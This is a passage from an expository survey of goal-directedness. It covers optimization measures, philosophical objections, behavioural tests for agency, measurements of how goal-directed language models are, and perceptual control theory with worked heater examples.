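If all the states in B are equally likely at the start, a natural measure of the optimization is log₂(|B| / |T|), where |B| and |T| are the numbers of states in B and T. Suppose a room is equally likely to start in any of 30 one-degree bands between 0 and 30 °C, and a heater with a thermostat always brings it to the band from 20 to 21 °C. It is just above freezing outside, so a room that starts too warm cools down while the heater is off. An observer lacks log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, of information about the room's band at the start and none at the end, so the thermostat scores about 4.9 bits. If the room could end up in either of two bands, the score would be log₂(15), or about 3.9 bits. REACTOR takes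 the robot from any of 24 squares to the lamp's square, so it scores log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits, as does SEARCHER.

The number of bits the heater removes depends on the baseline. If the temperature without the heater would be equally likely to fall in any of four bands around 20 °C, the heater removes 2 bits. If it would be in the right band half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other 29, the heater removes 1 + ½ log₂(29), or about 3.4 bits.

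A harder problem is that an unheated room in this weather also ends up in a single band, 0 to 1 °C, wherever it started. It loses the same 4.9 bits, so the heater removes no uncertainty compared with an unheated room. The heater only changes which band the room ends up in. If the outdoor temperature were equally likely to be in any of ten bands, and the unheated room followed it, the heater would remove log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, compared with an unheated room.

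Yudkowsky's measure captures the heater's effect on the final temperature by scoring how improbable that temperature would be without the heater. In this weather an unheated room never settles at 20 °C, so the heater's score is infinite, as REACTOR's was when compared with robots that only walk in straight lines.

### Six test cases

The table applies three of the definitions to standard cases. Flint discusses the ball, the bottle cap and the tree; some of the other entries are extrapolations.

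| Case | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Nagel | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | no, it is passive | no, its variables aren't independent | yes, weakly |
| Pendulum with friction | no, it is passive | no, for the same reason | yes, weakly |
| River | no, it is passive | no, if the marble doesn't count | yes |
| Bottle cap | no | no | no |
| Homing torpedo | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree | yes, where it grows toward light | yes, as a developing organism | yes |

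Flint's definition of an optimizing system excludes a frictionless pendulum, because a push gives it a new swing that it then keeps. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. Water in the bottle stays there, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

The river is a harder case than the ball. Rain that falls anywhere in its catchment area reaches the sea, and if something blocks the valley, the water rises until it finds a way over or round. REACTOR gets stuck, so if robustness to obstacles were all that mattered, a river would be a better goal-seeker than REACTOR.

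The torpedo passes every test. In Lee and McShea's version, the noise of a passing pod of whales draws it off course, and it turns back toward the ship once the noise fades. Its basin is still limited, because it will run out of fuel if it starts too far away. A tree is at least as robust in its own way, because it can regrow from the stump, but nobody can identify the part that does the optimizing.

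### Too many systems qualify

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), calls this objection the equilibrium problem. Many things that settle into a steady state are plastic and persistent, yet almost nobody thinks they all have goals. Nagel agreed that without a further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the term would distinguish nothing.

Bedau tried six readings or repairs of Nagel's independence condition, and none of them worked. If the condition only requires two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature counts as having a goal. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet under it still counts. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond separately to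 the blood.

Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones would also rule out systems that really are goal-directed, because the two balance in any system that works properly. Nagel's own revision makes an exception for a balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replied that a bowl also helps to bring about the marble's balance, since smashing the bowl would end that balance. The last proposal required that the causal connection not be simple or direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose causal connections are complicated and indirect but which still isn't goal-directed. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature.

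"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) treats purposeful behavior as requiring negative feedback. This requirement excludes marbles and pendulums more neatly, because neither has anything like a sensor, but it is hard to apply when there is no goal to send a signal.

Bedau's own solution was to make goal-directedness depend on value. A marble in a bowl has no goal, but if the same marble and bowl were an organ that helped an animal keep its balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, because their behaviour would be good for the animal. This is a poor fit for inner alignment, because people worry about trained systems that steer reliably toward outcomes that are good for nobody, and on this account such systems would have no goal.

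Others accept the marble as a very weak case of goal-directedness. Flint describes a continuous range from a ball in a valley to a ball in a valley with a robot that will lift it over any barrier. Tugby, who is not a reductionist about goals, thinks it is at least unclear whether Nagel should have tried to exclude the marble. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) questions whether the writers of that period were entitled to assume that goal-directedness is an objective kind, rather than something people project onto nature.

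In the AI version of the objection, Flint's reviewer argued that if any robust convergence is optimization, then pandemics and runaway global warming are optimization risks. The reviewer wanted to add learning to the definition, because an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. That seems right as an account of agents, but a mesa-controller may learn very little after training and can still be dangerous. Retargetability looks more useful for separating the marble from the missile. A thermostat's dial or a missile's stored target can change while the rest of the device keeps working, whereas changing where a marble ends up means remaking the bowl.

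### Goals that are absent or never reached

A torpedo can have a ship as its goal even if a decoy diverts it. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised cases like this against the cybernetic account in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed them in 1959. People can also pursue things that don't exist. They searched for the philosopher's stone, which could not have provided a feedback signal to correct their course. If a goal is the end that a system reaches, it is hard to say what the goal of these searches was.

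One reply is to define the goal by what would happen if conditions were different. In Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens, but the dog would have gone out if it had. Definitions in terms of basins already work this way, since they describe where a system would go from states that it may never be in. For example, the basin of a torpedo fired into an empty sea includes the states in which the sea has ships in it.

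Tugby discusses a difficulty with this reply. Suppose the dog really does want to get out, but when the door opens it feels the freezing air on its nose and decides to stay. Adding "provided its goal doesn't change" makes the definition circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" does too, though less obviously, because we have to know the goal to say which conditions are ideal. Tugby also asks what makes such conditional statements true, and suspects it is the dog's goals.

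This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what goals are without mentioning goals, but it matters less for machines. A torpedo would turn toward a ship on its left because of its wiring, which an engineer can explain without using the word "goal". The engineer can also test this by putting the torpedo in a tank with a ship on its left.

The other reply is that the system contains a representation of its goal. A thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees whether or not the room ever reaches that temperature. Critics answer that representing something that doesn't exist is a mental capacity and that thermostats don't have minds. The dial at least determines which temperatures count as errors, and explaining the behaviour probably requires no more than that. But this reply works only for systems that store a target, and REACTOR stores just its rules for moving toward a lamp.

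### Several goals at once

*E. coli* is attracted to more than one thing, and a bacterium that seeks both light and food can be persistent with respect to either. Anyone using Lee and McShea's formula therefore has to choose a goal before measuring. If the chosen goal is food, the pull of the light goes into R as a nuisance to correct for, and vice versa. Because the goal is chosen beforehand, the scores can't show that something has a goal, and Lee and McShea propose no threshold.

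A related problem is that the formal definition allows more than one target set even for a single heater. A room that always ends up between 20 and 21 °C also always ends up between 15 and 25 °C, so both ranges are target sets. The smallest set that the system reliably reaches is often too specific to be the goal, because it may include where the dust settles and other side effects that nobody would call part of the goal. Somebody therefore has to choose which features of the state to track, and the goal attributed to the system depends largely on that choice.

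A causal chain can also give a system several goals. A torpedo closes on a ship by centring a sound in its sensors, and hits the ship by closing on it. Each stage is an end that the torpedo reaches despite disturbances. Okasha makes a similar point about biology, where picking out one effect in a chain as "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and the same is probably true of "the" goal. This doesn't show that the torpedo has no goals, but it does mean that "what is its goal?" may have several correct answers. The torpedo reaches one of these ends without the others only when something breaks the chain, as when it centres the sound of a decoy and never hits the ship.

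### Which end was the goal?

A system's stability doesn't show that it was supposed to end up where it does, or that it got there because of the feature that interests us. Every animal dies, from any starting point and despite great efforts to avoid it, but death isn't usually its goal. Flint's definition can exclude some of these cases because it requires the target to be small, and there are far more ways for matter to be disordered than to be a living animal. Another way to exclude them is to look only at what the system does up to some fixed time.

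It is harder to say what goal a broken machine has. If a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too low, a room with the dial at 20 will stay at 23, and it will return to 23 after somebody opens a window. Bedau gives such cases as a reason not to count every equilibrium system as goal-directed, since a malfunctioning system would then have the wrong goal. But Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in a 1950 reply to Taylor that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's, and Tugby gives the example of a weapon that persistently pursues targets nobody meant it to attack. Their view seems more useful for alignment, because the problem can then be described as a difference between the designer's goal of 20 and the system's goal of 23.

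Looking inside a system might settle the matter. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that nobody observes the program, so our judgements must rest on behaviour. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we can tell that something has a goal is a separate question from what it is to have one. Hubinger and colleagues are on Mayr's side, since they define an optimizer by its internal structure. But nothing in a network's weights is labelled as its goal.

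When two possible goals have always gone together, a well-chosen disturbance can separate them. Okasha retells an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Wright thought this kept their oxygen supply constant, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is a more likely benefit. In nature, the light changes along with both oxygen supply and the risk from predators, but an experimenter can change the light alone with a lamp, and the plankton follow the light.

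## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Moving a lamp around plankton can show what goal their movements serve, but only if the observer already assumes they have one. It is harder to decide from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal at all.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as a rational agent helps to predict it. Someone who takes this intentional stance works out what the system would believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses physics and knowledge of the system's construction to predict it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

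People increasingly treat software this way too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But the stance works best when the observer already knows something about the system. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. We often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of an AI system, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that many combinations of the two will then fit the same actions.

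### Every policy maximizes something

A utility maximizer picks whatever has the highest expected utility. Some people have argued that a very intelligent AI must look like a utility maximizer, since otherwise its choices would be inconsistent in ways that leave it worse off. They have also argued that utility maximizers are dangerous. Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function.

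Every policy maximises some utility function. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible. This holds for a robot that constantly twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

Such a description predicts nothing, because an observer has to know what the policy does in every situation before writing down U. Suppose an observer watches REACTOR, the rule-based robot from the five-by-five grid, walk to the lamp from ten squares. "It is trying to reach the lamp" predicts what the robot will do from an eleventh square, but a function built from the ten observed walks doesn't cover that square.

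Shah expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. An observer who can't look inside the system needs another way to rule out utility functions that would fit any behaviour.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make two kinds of explanation compete. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent chooses the actions that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

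P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the goal-seeking models, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device models.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumed the triangle responded only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The agent explanation assumed it had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It even counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few device rules would have got it there.

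Whether an agent or a device better explains a behaviour depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a trajectory headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Device models explained it better than agents that could not switch goals. When agents were allowed to switch goals, the agent explanation was better by a huge margin.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network of DeepMind's go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It plays at a high level even without the program's tree search, just by responding to the position on the board. Its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. By this criterion, a system can have a goal without searching.

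### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

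In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing right gets it 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change and wants cheese will start choosing left.

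The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Whether something is an agent by this definition depends on what counts as the system. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

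### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if doing so helps predict behaviour. It also criticizes the adaptation test because someone must label some variables as "mechanisms", and the test can give different answers for the same situation with and without those labels.

Their measure starts with a proposed goal and a model of an agent whose success at that goal can be adjusted, from always making the worst choice, through choosing at random, to always making the best one. For each decision, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action taken, and subtracts the logarithm of the probability under random choice. The score is the expected total over all decisions, at the setting that best fits the behaviour. With two possible moves, a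 mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success.

Shah's problem returns if the proposed goals can be about the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only goals about other things, such as the state of the world. The score still depends on which variables the researchers choose, so a low score may just mean that they left out the relevant one.

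The score can also favour a goal other than the one the designer intended. In a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy at each size. The policy's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

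The score also cannot always separate means from ends. If a system influences next week's state only through tomorrow's, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. The adaptation test is better at separating them, but it requires the experimenter to intervene on the world and give the system information about the change.

### The same four systems under each test

The four systems compared here are a thermostat; a lookup table that stores REACTOR's move for each of the 600 arrangements of robot and lamp; a frozen network that learned the same moves by reinforcement learning; and SEARCHER, which plans. On the open grid, the table, the network and SEARCHER make identical moves.

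Suppose again that the lamp is two squares east and one north. A model of a perfect lamp-seeker gives each of the three shortest routes a probability of 1/3, while a model of a random mover gives each 1/64. The table, the network and the planner therefore all score ln(64/3), or about 3.06 nats, which equals the earlier figure of 4.4 bits.

| System | Agent or device? (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts to a changed world? (Kenton and colleagues) | Better than chance? (MacDermott and colleagues) |
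|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | borderline | no; yes with its designers | up to 0.69 per on/off decision |
| Lookup table | same as the planner | no; yes with whoever fills it in | 3.06 |
| Frozen network | same as the planner | no; yes with its training | 3.06 |
| Planner | agent, or borderline if devices can sense the lamp's direction | yes, if its simulation is updated | 3.06 |

If the robot's wiring is reversed, so that the command EAST moves it west, the table and the network still send EAST when the lamp is to the east, and the robot ends up against the western wall. SEARCHER does the same until somebody corrects its simulation, and then it walks to the lamp again. The network needs more training to recover.

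A frozen policy can be harmful even if it isn't an agent in this sense. A homing missile wouldn't adapt to reversed fins either, but it still hits ships when its fins work normally. Failing the test shows only that the system depends on the world responding as it did in training.

Counting the training process as part of the system creates a different problem. In the maze example, every door in training was red, and the agent learned to go to red things. If the programmers had rewarded something else, training would have produced a different agent. The test therefore correctly shows that training adapts to the reward, and by this test the goal of training and policy together is the base objective. But the deployed agent walks past a blue door to a red object, so the policy itself does not pursue that objective.

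The boundary between frozen and adaptive is also less sharp than in the table. A network with fixed weights but some memory of earlier steps could learn during a single run that its controls are reversed, and it would then pass the test whether or not it plans.

### Measurements on language models

Language models make it harder to separate trying from ability, because a model may fail at a task that it is doing its best to solve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with what it could have achieved:

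goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model scores 0.75 if it builds an 18 cm tower when random towers of blocks average 15 cm and using all its abilities would produce one of 19 cm. The researchers estimated the full-ability result by testing each model separately on parts of the task, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, and then simulating how well a model with those error rates would do on the whole task.

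The experiment covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

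These models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them. Its main weakness is that it only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly might score badly because it is pursuing speed instead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the behavioural tests, the model had to reach a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with ten runs on each of 300 grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

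Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a weak second goal or a bad habit.

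The internal part of the study used probes, small networks trained to read the positions of the model, the goal and the walls from the language model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map, with about 75% of cells right at best, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often acted sensibly on a faulty picture of the grid. But there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some of the agreement must be luck. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map.

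Another probe predicted upcoming moves from the model's activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model had reasoned about it, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. Using the earlier activity, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues also edited the model's activity to see whether its moves would change. Editing a single layer had no effect, but editing all the layers at once did. So the probes show that the information is there, but it is unclear how the model uses it.

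*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a range of recent language models did not generally act to obtain what they measurably preferred, though the tests left out the newest frontier models because of cost. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to infer the motivations and belief systems of language model agents from their actions. It identified motivations almost perfectly, but got the combined profile of motivation and beliefs right only 34.0% of the time, against 2.8% for guessing among the 36 profiles. This suggests that an agent's beliefs are harder to infer from its actions than its motivations.

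### What behaviour cannot show about search

Even a perfect record of an AI's behaviour in one setting may not determine what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, including their blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it on patients taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done and seen so far. One gives the first treatment a 20% success rate in the new patients and the second 80%, while the other gives 80% and 40%. Watching the AI in the old setting therefore cannot show which treatment it will choose.

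The old data do sometimes rule out a choice, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when. Their bounds apply to any system that acts as if it were choosing the best option according to some causal model, whatever happens inside it, so they can't be used to distinguish a planner from a reactive policy that behaves like one.

An obstacle on the grid separates SEARCHER from REACTOR, but a bigger lookup table could store a way round every obstacle the experimenter tries. Such a table becomes less plausible as the system passes more varied tests, because the table has to grow with every new situation. The tests still don't show whether the system uses a search or a better rule, since either could be more compact than the table.

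Decoding a plan from a network doesn't settle whether the network searches, either. Anyone who knows where the robot and the lamp are can predict REACTOR's whole route, and so could a probe that read those two positions from a network trained to behave like REACTOR. The probe would predict the route perfectly, although the network would never have compared routes.

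## Negative feedback and perceptual control theory

Nobody has to infer the goal of the simplest feedback systems from their behaviour, because three lines of arithmetic describe the whole mechanism. The same arithmetic shows how such a system can reach the wrong target as reliably as the right one.

### A heater in three lines

Suppose a room would be at d degrees with the heater off, and the heater adds o degrees to that. A sensor reads the temperature p (for "perception"), and the controller stores a target r, which engineers call the set point or reference. The controller repeats three steps:

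```
p = o + d          (read the temperature)
e = r - p          (find the error)
o = o + k * e      (adjust the heater)
```

Let r be 20, d be 10 and k be 0.5, with the heater initially off. Once the room's temperature has settled, it gets colder outside and d drops to 5.

| d | Heater (o) | Reading (p) | Error (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
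| 10 | 8.75 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10, after many more steps | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15, after many more steps | 20 | 0 |

The controller has no outdoor thermometer and never receives d. The heater still ends up supplying exactly 20 − d both times, because any other output leaves an error, and that error keeps changing the output.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 1 the room reaches 20 in one step. With k between 1 and 2 it overshoots but still settles, at 2 it swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

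A proportional controller instead outputs a fixed multiple of the current error, o = G × e. With G = 9, r = 20 and d = 10, the room settles where p = 9(20 − p) + 10, which gives p = 19. It can't settle at 20, because the error would then be zero and the heater would be off. If d drops to 5, the room settles at 18.5, so the controller cancels nine tenths of the change in d. A gain of 99 would hold the room at 19.9 when d is 10.

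The heater shouldn't jump to nine times the error, though, because it would add 90 degrees at the first step and remove 720 at the next. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), the American physicist William Powers showed that a step-by-step calculation works only if the output moves part of the way toward its new value each time. With a gain of 9, the room reaches 19 degrees in one step if the output moves a tenth of the way, but the temperature never settles if it moves a fifth of the way or more.

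### A sensor that reads five degrees high

The thermostat in an earlier section kept its room too warm because its sensor read too low. The equations show how a sensor error shifts the temperature. If the first controller's sensor instead reads five degrees too high, then p = o + d + 5. With d at 10, the heater stops adjusting once it adds 5 degrees, because the sensor then reads 20, although the room is at 15. If d drops to 5, the heater's output rises to 10 and brings the room back to 15.

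The controller corrects disturbances as quickly as before and its error signal still returns to zero, so nothing inside it indicates a problem. It pursues the wrong goal, without comparing any options, because it keeps the sensor's reading at 20 rather than the room's temperature.

Powers stated this as a general rule that control systems control what they sense. Engineers make a thermostat useful by ensuring that its reading depends only on the room's temperature. Someone who knows that a sensor is biased can also compensate for it. A navigator who knows that magnetic north differs from true north can steer a compass heading a few degrees off the intended course, and the owner of the faulty thermostat can set the dial to 25. Both need information beyond the biased reading.

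### Behaviour as the control of perception

Powers thought that animals and people work like this too. The theory was first stated in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960). Powers and Clark were physicists who had worked on the model for several years before they learned much psychology. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers summed up the theory as "behavior is the control of perception". Researchers now call it perceptual control theory.

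According to perceptual control theory, an organism varies its movements as needed to keep certain perceptions near their references, rather than aiming to produce particular movements. The heater similarly varies its output to keep one reading at 20. A person in a shower controls how warm the water feels, turning the tap as far as needed.

The cyberneticists had already linked purpose to feedback, but Powers thought that psychologists had misread their diagrams. Engineers draw the reference as an input because somebody outside the machine sets it, and psychologists mistook this input for a sensory stimulus. According to Powers, an animal's references come from inside it, and an observer can infer them only from the states in which the animal keeps its perceptions.

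He also described how an outside observer can misread a controller. Take a bird whose eyes can't move in its head, watching a bug. On Powers's account, any drift of the bug's image on the retina makes the head turn until the drift is gone, so the head follows the bug precisely. An observer might conclude that the bug's position causes the head movement through some finely calibrated mechanism in the bird. But if the head follows well, the image hardly moves, so the supposed stimulus is almost constant. Powers attributed the precise match between bug and head to the geometry of the situation, which means the match would change little even if the bird's nervous system were quite irregular.

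Powers tested this by asking people to hold a cursor still with a handle while a computer pushed the cursor around. The computer then changed the handle's effect, so that it moved the cursor three times as strongly near the edges of its range as in the middle. People changed their movements to compensate, and most of them noticed nothing. A curve relating the computer's pushes to people's responses would have reflected the handle's effect on the cursor.

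Powers applied the same reasoning to rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its intake at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat needs to earn only one, and with two free pellets it stops pressing. Powers thought this agreed with what experimenters had seen, except when a pellet takes so many presses that the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

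### Loops that set the references of other loops

A heater has one control loop, but Powers and colleagues described a person as a hierarchy of them. Only the lowest loops drive muscles directly. A higher loop acts by changing the reference values of the loops below it.

*Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) arranges perceptions in nine orders. The examples here, for somebody driving to work, are illustrations.

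| Order | What the driver keeps in a chosen state |
|---|---|
| System concept | being a good colleague |
| Principle | punctuality |
| Program | take the bridge, or the tunnel if the bridge is busy |
| Relationship | a gap of 40 metres to the car ahead |
| Sequence | mirror, signal, turn |
| Transition | the speed at which the road goes by |
| Configuration | the lane markings in the right place in the windscreen |
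| Sensation | the feel of the wheel |
| Intensity | the pressure of the foot on the pedal |

If the gap grows to 50 metres, the relationship loop raises the reference for speed from, say, 90 to 95 km/h. The speed is now below its reference, so the speed loop raises the reference for pedal pressure, and the lowest loop tenses the leg until the pressure matches. When the car comes to a hill, the speed loop corrects most of the slowdown before the gap has changed much.

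The upper rows are less certain than the lower ones. Powers wrote that in suggesting content for the model he had gone beyond what he knew and had probably made mistakes. The hierarchy also doesn't rule out search. A driver who estimates the travel time by bridge and by tunnel and takes the faster route is selecting, in Demski's sense, even if every lower loop only corrects errors.

### When two loops share a variable

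The 1973 book also has a chapter on conflict, which arises when two loops try to hold the same variable at different values. For example, two of the simple controllers could share a room with d at 10, where one runs a heater with a reference of 20 and the other runs an air conditioner with a reference of 18. The room settles at 19, which leaves each controller with an error of one degree. With k = 0.5, the heater adds another half degree at every step and the air conditioner removes another half degree.

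Eventually the heater or the air conditioner reaches its maximum output. If the air conditioner can remove at most 15 degrees, the heater brings the room to 20, but it has to supply 25 degrees of warming instead of the 10 it would need without the air conditioner.

Neither controller has a reference of 19, but an observer who opened a window during the conflict would see the room return to 19 and might reasonably conclude that something was aiming for it. This is a problem for inferring a single goal from the behaviour of a system with several parts, because a stable outcome can be a stalemate between goals.

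### The test for the controlled variable

The theory comes with a procedure for finding out what a system controls:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, gently enough that the system could still compensate.
3. Work out how much the variable would change if nobody were controlling it, and compare this with how much it does change.
4. If it changes much less than expected, check that the system's own actions are responsible, and that the control disappears when the system can no longer sense the variable.

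Powers tried this with four cursors on a screen and one handle. The handle moved two of the cursors one way and the other two the opposite way, and each cursor had its own random disturbance. Each person chose a cursor and held it steady without saying which one it was. Powers scored each cursor by

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

so that a cursor nobody controlled would score about 0. The chosen one typically scored between −4 and −9, which means that its standard deviation was between a fifth and a tenth of what it would have been without control. In ten-minute runs the other three scored close to 0. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference.

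Next, Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. They kept two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, or kept three in a straight line. Powers counted 16 static quantities that a person could control with that one handle, though only one at a time. An observer who tested each cursor separately would have missed most of them. Like the measures of goal-directedness in the previous section, the test can only confirm a goal that the experimenter has thought of.

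People are bad at guessing which variable someone is controlling. *Control blindness* showed observers the movements of a person who was keeping a knot between two rubber bands in a fixed position. Most observers failed to notice the knot, and some inferred elaborate goals, such as drawing two kangaroos boxing.

Even when a person's goal seems obvious, their behavior may also fit another goal. People keeping a cursor level with a moving target might be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the angle of the line joining them. Moving the target and cursor further apart sideways changes the angle but not the vertical distance. Two people tracked a target at sideways separations of up to 20 cm, and they did worse as the separation grew. A simulated controller of the angle predicted this decline almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), while a controller of distance predicted it much less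 accurately (0.51). The distance model could fit about as well if small distances were also assumed to become harder to see, but this required a separate adjustment for each separation.

### What tracking experiments show

Richard Marken, a psychologist who has worked on the theory for decades, offers a tracking task online as *Nature of Control*. The user moves a mouse to keep a cursor under a fixed line while an invisible disturbance pushes the cursor around. For a practised user, the results are usually these:

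| Pair of variables | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cursor and mouse | between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Mouse and disturbance | beyond −0.99 |
| User's mouse and a simulated controller's mouse | about 0.99 |

So the mouse movements hardly correlate with the cursor, which the user can see, but have an almost perfect negative correlation with the disturbance, which the user can't see. Powers had reported the same pattern in 1978 and concluded that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down for such systems.

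That conclusion goes too far. The cursor's position is the mouse's position plus the disturbance, so if the cursor stays still, the mouse must cancel the disturbance, however the user decides to move it. A planner that did the task well would produce the same correlation. The low correlation between cursor and mouse also doesn't show that the cursor has no influence on the user's movements. In the heater, the error causes every change in output, but the two can be almost uncorrelated over a long run because the output adds up past errors. The experiments do show that a low correlation between what a system senses and what it does is no evidence that the system isn't responding.

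Marken's *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* tries to rule out one remaining explanation, that some unmeasured feature of the cursor's movement drives the hand. The same disturbance occurs twice in one run. The hand makes nearly the same movements both times, but the cursor's small remaining movements differ, so no fixed feature of them can account for what the hand does. A perfectly regular controller would have produced the same cursor path both times, so the difference probably comes from small irregularities in the person's movements, which the loop then corrects.

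A better test of the theory is whether a simulated controller predicts people it wasn't fitted to, or the same people later. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, twenty adults did 45 one-minute runs each, the last 15 a week after the rest. The models' settings differed between people and stayed fairly stable within each person, and a model fitted to one person's early runs simulated that person better than models fitted to other people did. This supports the control model as a description of tracking, but provides little evidence about principles or system concepts.

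### Catching a fly ball

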